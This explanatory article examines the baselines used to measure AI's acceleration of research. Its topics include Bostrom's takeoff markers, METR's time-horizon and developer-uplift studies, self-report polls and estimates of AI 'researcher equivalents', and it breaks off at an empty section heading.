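# Baselines for measuring how fast AI could advance science

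## What a baseline for research speed is

A baseline for research speed is the reference point for comparing an AI system's research speed or output. Every claim that AI accelerates science has one, though it is often unstated. For example, the claim that an AI system "does research ten times faster" could mean that it does an hour of a researcher's thinking in six minutes, that it does as much work as ten researchers thinking at normal speed, or that a whole field now makes ten years' worth of discoveries in one.

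A researcher working at ten times normal speed and a team of ten working at normal speed supply the same amount of labor, ten researcher-years per calendar year, but they can take different amounts of time to finish the same job. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes from a 2014 online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of looking up a single fact on the internet. The fast person finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one would, because there is little work to divide. Neither the researchers' speed nor their total labor is enough to determine how quickly a field advances, since researchers also need computing power, equipment and data, and must wait for their experiments to finish.

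### Takeoff and Bostrom's diagram

Baselines matter in arguments about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People expect such a period because AI can help to build better AI, which can then help more. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives the example of a coding assistant that does perhaps 1% of the work of creating a new AI, followed by successors that do 5%, 50% and finally all of it. Progress speeds up as that share grows. Forecasters disagree about how long takeoff would last, partly because they disagree about when it begins and ends. "Roughly human-level" could mean as capable as one ordinary adult, a leading research team or everyone combined. Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do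 them all.

Bostrom proposed an earlier set of markers in his 2014 book. His diagram plots the ability of the most advanced AI system over time, with horizontal lines marking levels the curve passes as it rises. The lowest line is the human baseline, the ability of one representative adult with the information sources and technological aids available in developed countries. Takeoff begins when the AI curve reaches this line. The civilization baseline is higher and marks the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. Takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, a level vastly greater than that combined ability.

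Bostrom fixed both baselines at the time of his book, so that later gains in human ability would not change them. This keeps the measurement consistent but makes it less relevant. An adult with 2026 AI assistants can do things that Bostrom's 2014 adult could not, so a system that looks ten times as productive as the 2014 adult may have a much smaller lead over the 2026 adult.

He also marked a crossover, the point beyond which an AI system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions and no longer from other people's work on it. His rough formula for the speed of improvement explains the idea:

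rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the system, the project that runs it and the rest of the world. The crossover is the point where the system starts to contribute more than the other two combined. A larger or better-equipped human research community therefore puts the crossover higher on the diagram.

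Ordinary tools fall far short of it. *Superintelligence 6*, the same reading group's notes on this part of the book, gives the example of Google making web search 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the company's next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast as the last. Google's own work would speed up by most of that 10% only if its products did nearly everything its employees' work depends on.

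Bostrom expected that, past the crossover, a system's growing ability would speed up its further growth. In one of his illustrations, outside effort alone doubles a system's ability every 18 months. The system's own effort then reaches the level of the outside effort and keeps growing with its ability. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system's ability has grown a thousandfold. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on recalcitrance continuing to fall in inverse proportion to the system's ability. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI supplies all the effort, the same formula gives exponential growth with a fixed doubling time, which might be long or short.

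Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff leaves time to negotiate treaties and train new experts, while a fast one leaves humanity little to rely on except preparations it has already made. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* finds his case weak, partly because he didn't indicate how much optimization power would grow or where the crossover would lie. The diagram has the same gap. It shows which landmarks to look for, but its vertical axis has no unit, so it doesn't show how far apart they are. Bostrom himself said the formula is only qualitative until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence and effort.

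### Speed, number and quality

Choosing a unit for that axis is hard because an AI system can exceed humans in different ways. Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence, his word for intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general domains.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do all that a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. For example, a computer simulation of a human brain running at ten thousand times the speed of the original could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. This form of superintelligence is the easiest to measure, by dividing the time a person needs for a task by the time the machine needs. The ratio measures serial speed, which is how fast one researcher or AI copy works through steps that must follow one another. The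 speedup applies only to thinking, though. To the simulated brain, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet, and a chemical reaction or a clinical trial would seem similarly slow.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any present system. Bostrom imagined a "MegaEarth" with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. If one person in 10 billion is a genius of Newton's or Einstein's caliber, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. The natural measure for this form of superintelligence is the number of researchers or AI instances working in parallel. But adding more of them speeds up research only when they can split a problem into parts and then solve and check each part separately, as engineers do with the components of a space shuttle.

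A group also spends effort on communication, and it cannot produce any single item as fast as a comparable fast mind could. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a speed intelligence can do at least as well as a comparable collective at anything the collective can do. The one apparent exception is that groups combine people with different knowledge and approaches. The notes dismiss this exception because a single fast mind could take different approaches at different times. If that is right, "ten times faster" is a weaker claim when it means ten workers than when it means one worker who is ten times as fast, even though both provide the same number of working hours.

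Quality superintelligence is hard to measure by speed. Bostrom defined it as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", and compared the gap to the one between humans and chimpanzees or dolphins. The reading-group notes illustrate the differences between kinds of superintelligence with a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. There is no obvious way to say that a cake is ten times better, and the same is true of ideas. If a system had an idea that no unaided person would ever have had, there would be no finite answer to how much longer a person would have taken.

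One way to measure AI's benefit to research is to ask researchers what they would give up to keep it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company asked its researchers what they would trade to keep its best coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These answers are opinions, and they lump speed, quantity and quality together, but they express the combined benefit in countable units.

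### Labor, work and progress

A comparison of research speed can also be unclear about what it measures, which could be the labor that goes into research, the work that gets done or the progress that results. Research labor is the thinking and hands-on work of researchers, human or AI. It excludes computing power, equipment and data, and people usually measure it in hours or number of workers. Work done means finished tasks, such as a program that runs or an experiment with a result. Progress is the change in what a field knows or can build.

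OpenAI similarly divides its own report into the inputs to AI research, the process that turns them into better models, and the outputs, which are improvements in what the models can do. Inputs and outputs can change at very different rates. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, up 62% from September. This increase in an input does not mean that OpenAI's models improved 62% faster.

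Figures for AI's effect on research speed can differ widely, as a calculation by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, shows. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimated what this implied for the company's research as a whole. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI had not sped up the other half. Under a standard economic formula, a researcher's total output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This factor is the labor uplift, meaning how many times as much work researchers get done with AI as they would without it. But Anthropic's progress also depends on computing power, and coding agents do not add more computers. Allowing for that, Kwa estimated that research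 and development sped up by a factor of about 1.8.

So the same staff in the same quarter were eight times, 2.8 times or 1.8 times as fast, depending on the measure. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions, and he noted that AI may use more lines of code than a person would for the same function. His rough central guess, from an older experiment, is that it uses 1.83 times as many, which would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. The order of the three figures is much more certain than their values, because coding is only part of a researcher's job and labor is only part of what research needs.

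"Work done" can mean two things. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, the difference in how long tasks take, and value, which it defined by what respondents, their teams or their leaders "would find valuable". A researcher with a coding agent may quickly complete many tasks that were never worth doing by hand. Kwa mentions colleagues who redid a project's entire statistical method for one check. Counting such tasks inflates a measure of speed, while timing only the old tasks misses any valuable new ones that AI makes possible. METR regards value as closer to what it wants to know, but respondents have to judge it for themselves, whereas an observer could in principle check a claim about speed by timing the work.

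### One researcher, all researchers and the past

The baselines in use fall into three families. The most familiar compares AI with one researcher. It resembles Bostrom's human baseline, with a trained scientist or engineer in place of the representative adult, and it suits claims about a particular person's working day. Another compares AI with all researchers and derives from the civilization baseline. The third uses a company's research staff, which falls between the other two in size. The choice of baseline greatly changes the figure. An AI workforce that does as much as a thousand researchers scores 1,000 against one of them, but at most 0.1% against the world's millions of researchers.

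The remaining family of baselines uses the past pace of progress. One researcher and all researchers correspond to heights on Bostrom's diagram, whereas the past pace corresponds to the curve's earlier slope. METR made this kind of comparison in November 2026, after an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that the models' test scores began rising 1.9 times as fast around October 2025.

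The same study produced a far higher number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This doesn't contradict the 1.9, which compares a company's recent models with its older ones on tasks with clear enough answers to grade, whereas the 12 comes from staff's estimates of their own productivity, gathered partly through informal polls. The 1.9 also doesn't isolate the effect of AI. METR credited AI with most of the acceleration, but Rodriguez notes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped to start it. Separating out AI's share requires a progress multiplier, which compares a field's progress with AI to the progress it would have made without it.

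## Measuring AI against a single researcher

Comparing an AI system with a single researcher means little without specifying who the researcher is, how much time and which tools each has, how many attempts each gets, and what counts as success.

Suppose an AI agent takes 30 minutes to attempt a programming task and succeeds half the time. A good programmer who has never seen the code needs ten hours for the same task. The specialist who maintains the code needs one hour, or 30 minutes with an AI assistant.

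| Comparison | Person's time | Agent's time | Agent's speed relative to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer without AI, against one successful attempt | 10 hours | 0.5 hours | 20 times |
| Specialist without AI, against one successful attempt | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 2 times |
| Specialist without AI, counting the agent's failures | 1 hour | 1 hour | Equal |
| Specialist with AI, counting the agent's failures | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | Half |

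The last two rows assume that the agent's attempts are independent, so that it needs two on average, and that someone notices each failure at once. Four copies of the agent running in parallel have a 1 − 0.5⁴ chance, about 94%, of producing at least one success in the first 30 minutes. That helps only if someone can pick out the successful attempt, which is easy for a program with an automatic test but hard for a theory.

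### Matched tasks

The cleanest way to settle these choices is to give people and AI agents the same problem under the same conditions. *RE-Bench*, a test that Wijk, Lin and colleagues built at METR in 2024, set seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as speeding up a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Every participant, human or AI, had a starting solution, a machine with one to six high-end AI chips and a way to score their progress. Sixty-one human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, of which 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat METR's own strong solutions.

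Whether the AI agents or the human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents produced and tested new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but most of those solutions scored close to zero, and extra time helped the agents less than it helped the experts. The agents did occasionally find very good solutions, and on the graphics-chip problem OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each beat all nine experts who tried it.

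For the longer time budgets, Wijk and colleagues took the best result from several independent attempts. The human score at 32 hours is therefore the best result from four experts who each worked for eight hours, which is a harder standard for AI to meet than one typical expert.

Both of those models are now far behind the frontier, so their scores no longer describe what AI can do. METR has since compared people and AI agents by money spent instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

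METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful gains, of about 1% and 1.5%. The human estimate is shaky because it relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind past improvements. The interviews also showed that most of the contributors' hours went into ideas that failed, so timing only the successful ideas would make the human baseline look far faster than it is.

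### Task length

METR is better known for the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR pays people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

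chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The formula doesn't include the time the model takes, so the time horizon measures difficulty rather than speed. A model with a 12-hour horizon might take 20 minutes or two days to finish a 12-hour task.

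*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons that grew from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. But a model's measured horizon depends heavily on how METR sets up the comparison.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58. If the same curve held at 95% success, the horizon would be roughly two minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to a horizon of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's main complaint is that a 50% standard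 does not address reliability at all. That standard may be enough for a researcher who can test an agent's work automatically, but not for one who must check everything by hand.

The choice of person matters about as much. METR's times represent a generally skilled programmer, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. Measured against an expert ten times faster, a 12-hour horizon would shrink to little more than an hour. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of the data by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between METR's testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the testers' failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, because averaging only the successes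 makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

Changing the tasks has also changed the results for the same models. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026).

The growth rate of time horizons is more robust than their estimated lengths. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. An error that makes every task look twice as long would double every horizon but would not change the doubling time. The estimated doubling time could still be wrong if the error differs between short and long tasks, which could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

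Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes much further and argues that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance. He objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers on unrealistic tasks. A computer can score every task, no task involves working with anyone else, and very few penalize mistakes. These are good reasons not to read "12 hours" as 12 hours of a researcher's job, but weaker reasons to dismiss the trend, since METR compared both weak and strong models with the same people on similar tasks.

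The more serious problem in 2026 has been that METR's tasks became too easy for the best models. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones METR had. As Lee points out, the model's 12-hour estimate therefore had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR responded in November with a new set of tests, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Longer tasks make the human baseline harder to establish, though, because METR has to estimate how long a person would need when none of its testers finishes a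 task.

METR also added tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new test of AI ability, which its own researchers would grade. It rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, but its staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work like this has no agreed point of completion, so a time horizon is hard to define, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain difficult to establish.

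### Success on real assignments

Companies can avoid artificial tasks by studying the work their researchers already give to AI. In November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for its coding agents, grouped by its estimate of how long each task would take a person. Between March and October, the agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones.

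Researchers choose which assignments to delegate, however, and may have learned to pick ones that suit the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes could explain part of the improvement. Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor the training of a model, 35% of assignments to launch it and 25% of assignments to write code for running finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

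How much an agent speeds up a researcher depends on both its success rate and the time people spend instructing it and checking its output. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and instructing and checking it takes half an hour. If the researcher has to start again after each failure, the task takes an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours of human time, which makes the researcher about 1.4 times as fast. If instructing and checking takes an hour, the researcher is only about 1.15 times as fast, and if the success rate also falls to 25%, delegation wastes time. Checking can easily take that long because, according to TechRadar, assignments that appear finished sometimes contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

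Real assignments also give much shorter horizons than METR's tasks do. From the companies' data, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Even if experts are ten times as fast as METR's programmers, a three- to fourfold gap would remain. Messier work probably accounts for much of it, and some may come from extending the benchmark trend to models that METR had not measured. The benchmark charts could still be right about well-specified tasks, which are only part of research, though Naam takes the gap as proof that the charts are wrong about the real world.

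Infobae reports that in an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The poll comes unusually close to comparing AI directly with one person, but it records preferences rather than measured performance, and a mid-career engineer is a lower standard than a leading researcher. The researchers who worked on the main stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

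The company also reports how long its agents run, a figure that is easy to mistake for a comparison with human work. In October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that an earlier figure, 3.1 workdays, came from adding up the running time of every agent, including those started by other agents, and dividing by eight hours. An agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful therefore adds far more to the total than one that finishes a week's work in five minutes.

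### Months of work in a day

Some claims about "AI scientists", systems that carry out a whole study, use much longer units of researcher time. A prominent example is Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in November 2025. Given a dataset and a research goal, Kosmos runs for up to 12 hours while many agents search the literature and analyze the data in parallel. Its developers reported that it read 1,500 papers and ran 42,000 lines of code in an average run. Collaborating scientists estimated that one long run was equivalent to about six months of their own research.

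Nobody timed a scientist doing the same study. The six-month figure is an average of the collaborators' opinions after they had seen the results. The developers supported it with a calculation that allowed 15 minutes to read each paper and two hours for each data analysis, which came to about four months of full-time work. Reading the 1,500 papers accounts for 375 hours of that. But an expert would already know many of the papers and skip most of the others. The calculation therefore estimates how long a person would take to repeat all of Kosmos's steps, when a person trying to answer the same question could do less work.

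Six months is about 1,000 working hours, so a 12-hour run would be more than 80 times as fast as a scientist. Much of that speedup comes from agents working at the same time, and it doesn't account for the time needed to check the results. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in Kosmos's reports to be accurate. A reader who doesn't know which statements are wrong may have to redo much of the analysis before relying on any of it.

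### Researchers with and without AI

Most researchers use AI as an assistant, so another approach is to compare people who have it with people who don't. The labor uplift for a task is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. METR ran a randomized trial of this kind between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. According to METR's account of the follow-up (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That is an uplift of about 0.84. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

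METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks appeared to take 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, uplifts of about 1.22 and 1.04. Neither result ruled out a slowdown. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

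By February 2026 METR had concluded that the trial no longer gave reliable estimates. More developers were refusing to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they were holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The data would miss the tenfold speedup on such tasks, so METR thought its estimates were probably too low. Task times had also become unreliable because developers worked on other things while their agents ran.

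METR lists several possible remedies, including shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Each has a drawback. Fixed tasks, for example, stop developers from holding back the ones where AI helps most, but they no longer represent the work each person would have chosen.

Self-reports avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, since nobody has to give it up to answer a question. They also produce the highest figures, such as the 12-fold average from Anthropic's staff in October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff polls, which ran on Slack, very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's speedup is not the whole company's.

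METR had already criticized a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. That survey supported a reassuring conclusion and the October polls supported an alarming one, so METR was objecting to the method rather than to answers it disliked.

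A question about working without AI is also hard to answer for a researcher who has used agents every day for a year, because they have no recent experience of working without them and may count tasks that were never worth doing by hand. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, describes other information METR had, including about 15 staff interviews and internal surveys broken down by team. Outsiders can't use most of this information to check the polls, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

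### Arguments for and against the baseline

The best argument for comparing AI with one researcher is that people can run the comparison directly. An evaluator can recruit an expert, give an AI agent the same problem and compare the results within a day, whereas nobody can rerun a whole field without AI. A poor result is also useful evidence. Wijk and colleagues reasoned that if agents do much worse than experts with the same resources, they probably can't automate those experts' work. Matching the experts wouldn't prove that agents can automate it, because an agent that matches an expert on seven problems with clear scores might still be unable to decide which problem to work on.

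Critics of the baseline can object that no researcher really works alone. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 recorded improvements. METR's agents began from the 78th of these records, so they inherited nearly all of that work, as would any person who joined the contest at the same point. Comparing the agent with such a newcomer measures which of them adds more to a shared stock of ideas, but not how long either would have needed to build up that stock.

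The baseline also doesn't account for how easily companies can copy AI agents. Training another human expert takes many years, while a company can start another copy of an agent as soon as it has the computing power. An agent that did half as much research as one person would look unimpressive on this baseline, but 10,000 copies would supply as much labor as 5,000 researchers if their total output grew in proportion to their number.

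## Measuring AI against all human research

The usual collective baselines are one company's staff, one field and all of humanity. Five thousand extra researchers could double the research staff of a leading AI company but would add only about 0.05% to the world's.

### How many researchers there are

A company's staff is the easiest baseline to count, and the natural one for measuring how much AI speeds up that company's own work. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at about 10,000, not all of whom do research.

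A research field has no payroll listing everyone who works in it, so researchers who study AI progress have estimated a field's size by counting everyone who has published a paper in it. The estimate depends on where they draw the field's boundary. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a narrow boundary leaves out people in neighboring fields whose work also drives progress, while a broad one counts too many people.

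National surveys count researchers in full-time equivalents, so a professor who spends half her working hours on research counts as half a researcher. According to Our World in Data, the count includes graduate students and research managers, and it covers the humanities as well as science and engineering. *How many people in the world do research and development?* reports UNESCO's figure of 7.8 million researchers worldwide in 2013. Medipol University's *Goal 9 • Industry, Innovation and Infrastructure* gives 1,143 researchers per million people in 2015 and 1,352 in 2021. Multiplying by the world's population gives about 8.5 million and 10.7 million, or growth of about 4% a year. Global Issues' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* (2021) reports that the number of scientists rose 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, or about 3.3% a year. Bostrom's civilization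 baseline is larger than these counts because it includes the intellectual ability of people who do no research.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the worldwide baseline to argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It measures AI's research labor by the number of remote human researchers who could make the same contribution. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human research labor grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's grows more than 500 times faster. Once the two are about equal, the total will start to grow at close to AI's rate, and technology will advance much faster.

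Growth in total research labor could speed up suddenly. Suppose AI supplies 1% as much research labor as humans do, and AI labor grows 25-fold a year while human labor grows 4%. Total research labor would rise by 28% in the first year and 5.7-fold in the second.

The premise about human researchers is the least controversial, and the surveys support it. Headcounts may miss improvements in training and tools, but MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for these in principle by defining human research labor as the number of researchers times their average productivity. Even if human research labor grew by 10% a year, AI research labor would be growing so much faster that the argument would hardly change.

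The figure for AI comes from multiplying two trends. Software progress was cutting the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together these would let companies run 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year. A 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% growth rate of human research and is the basis for "more than 500 times faster". The phrase compares growth rates, not the amount of work done. The ratio is much smaller, about 82, if both growth rates are continuously compounded.

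MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that growth like this will slow as companies run short of electricity, chips and data. They estimated that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before running into such limits. In their conservative scenario, this growth has already ended when AI matches human research. AI research labor then grows fivefold a year, because algorithms improve 2.5-fold and the computing power for running models doubles. That is still a ten-million-fold increase in a decade.

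The trend has continued so far. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the share spent on running models stays constant, each year these companies can buy roughly 40 to 50 times as much AI work of a fixed quality as the year before.

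It is harder to show that AI's research labor will ever equal humanity's. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this likely within two decades and quite possible within one. Much of their evidence was test scores, such as AI systems going from near-random guessing to beating PhD-level experts on science questions in 18 months. They raise the main objection themselves, which is that test problems are self-contained and give quick feedback, while researchers have to choose what to work on, coordinate with other teams and wait days for results. They reply that companies have huge incentives to close the gap, and that models should improve at least as much again as they did between GPT-2, which could barely answer a question coherently, and GPT-4.

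Progress since then has supported their argument. They cited an estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and Chan and colleagues estimate that it has doubled about every three months since 2024. But task length doesn't measure how much of research consists of tasks AI can do, and running more agents doesn't help with the tasks AI can't do.

The last step is to estimate how much progress the added research labor would produce. MacAskill and Moorhouse's model allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. In the model, a century of progress in a decade requires research labor to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. The ten-million-fold growth of the conservative scenario would, in the same model, produce more than 300 years' worth of progress.

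Critics can reply that research also needs experiments and equipment, which don't multiply along with AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow drug trials. They add that with so much labor available, AI would design far better experiments and get more out of existing data. To be cautious, they raise the required growth in research labor to 10,000-fold.

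That higher figure is an assumption, not a result derived from data on experiments. If a clinical trial takes five years, a thousand times as much thinking may shorten it only a little. Averaging progress across fields also requires deciding how much each field counts. If a decade produced a century's worth of mathematics and ten years' worth of medicine, the overall acceleration could be enormous or modest, depending on those weights. The argument is therefore much stronger about research labor than about scientific progress.

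### Turning computing power into researchers

Comparing AI with the world's researchers requires some way to express computing power as a number of people. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, divide the amount of text a company's models can generate in a day by the amount they need for a day's research. The unit is the token, a word or piece of a word:

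researcher equivalents = tokens generated per day ÷ tokens per researcher-day

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems, models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. They conclude that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers once AI reaches expert level.

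The method comes from Epoch AI, whose own estimate for OpenAI was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. Most of that uncertainty is about how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that standard, the 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI could generate would equal the thinking of 80 million people. On METR's software tasks, however, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers. An older method divides the computing power of OpenAI's chips by an estimate of the human brain's and gives about 100,000 workers.

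| Basis of conversion | Researcher equivalents | Relative to 10,000 staff at leading AI companies | Relative to 10.7 million researchers worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of a human brain | 100,000 | 10 times | 0.01 times |
| GPT-5's tokens on METR's software tasks | 2.4–24 million | 240–2,400 times | 0.2–2.2 times |
| Models' tokens on RE-Bench | 20 million | 2,000 times | 1.9 times |
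| Speed of human thought | 80 million | 8,000 times | 7.5 times |

Under all four conversions, one company's computers could run more AI workers than the leading AI companies employ. Whether they could run as many as there are researchers in the world depends on which conversion is used.

The calculation behind the 20 million makes several assumptions:

- Expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's models. Chan and colleagues state this one themselves. The models in RE-Bench were not at expert level, since human experts scored slightly higher with eight hours per problem. If matching the experts took 100 times as many tokens, OpenAI could run 200,000 researchers instead of 20 million.
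- All of the company's capacity for running models goes to research. In practice, OpenAI also has to serve its customers.
- A run of up to eight hours is worth a researcher's working day, even when it produces nothing useful.
- The researchers have whatever computers and equipment they need for experiments. The sum counts only the computing power that generates their thoughts.
- Their work adds up, so that 20 million copies can all find different and useful things to do.

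Capacity also differs from present output. Epoch AI stresses that its estimate of 7 million workers applies only to tasks that AI can already do, and that OpenAI couldn't use them to replace 7 million employees. A researcher equivalent can replace a researcher only when AI can do the whole job.

### Individual minds and the scientific community

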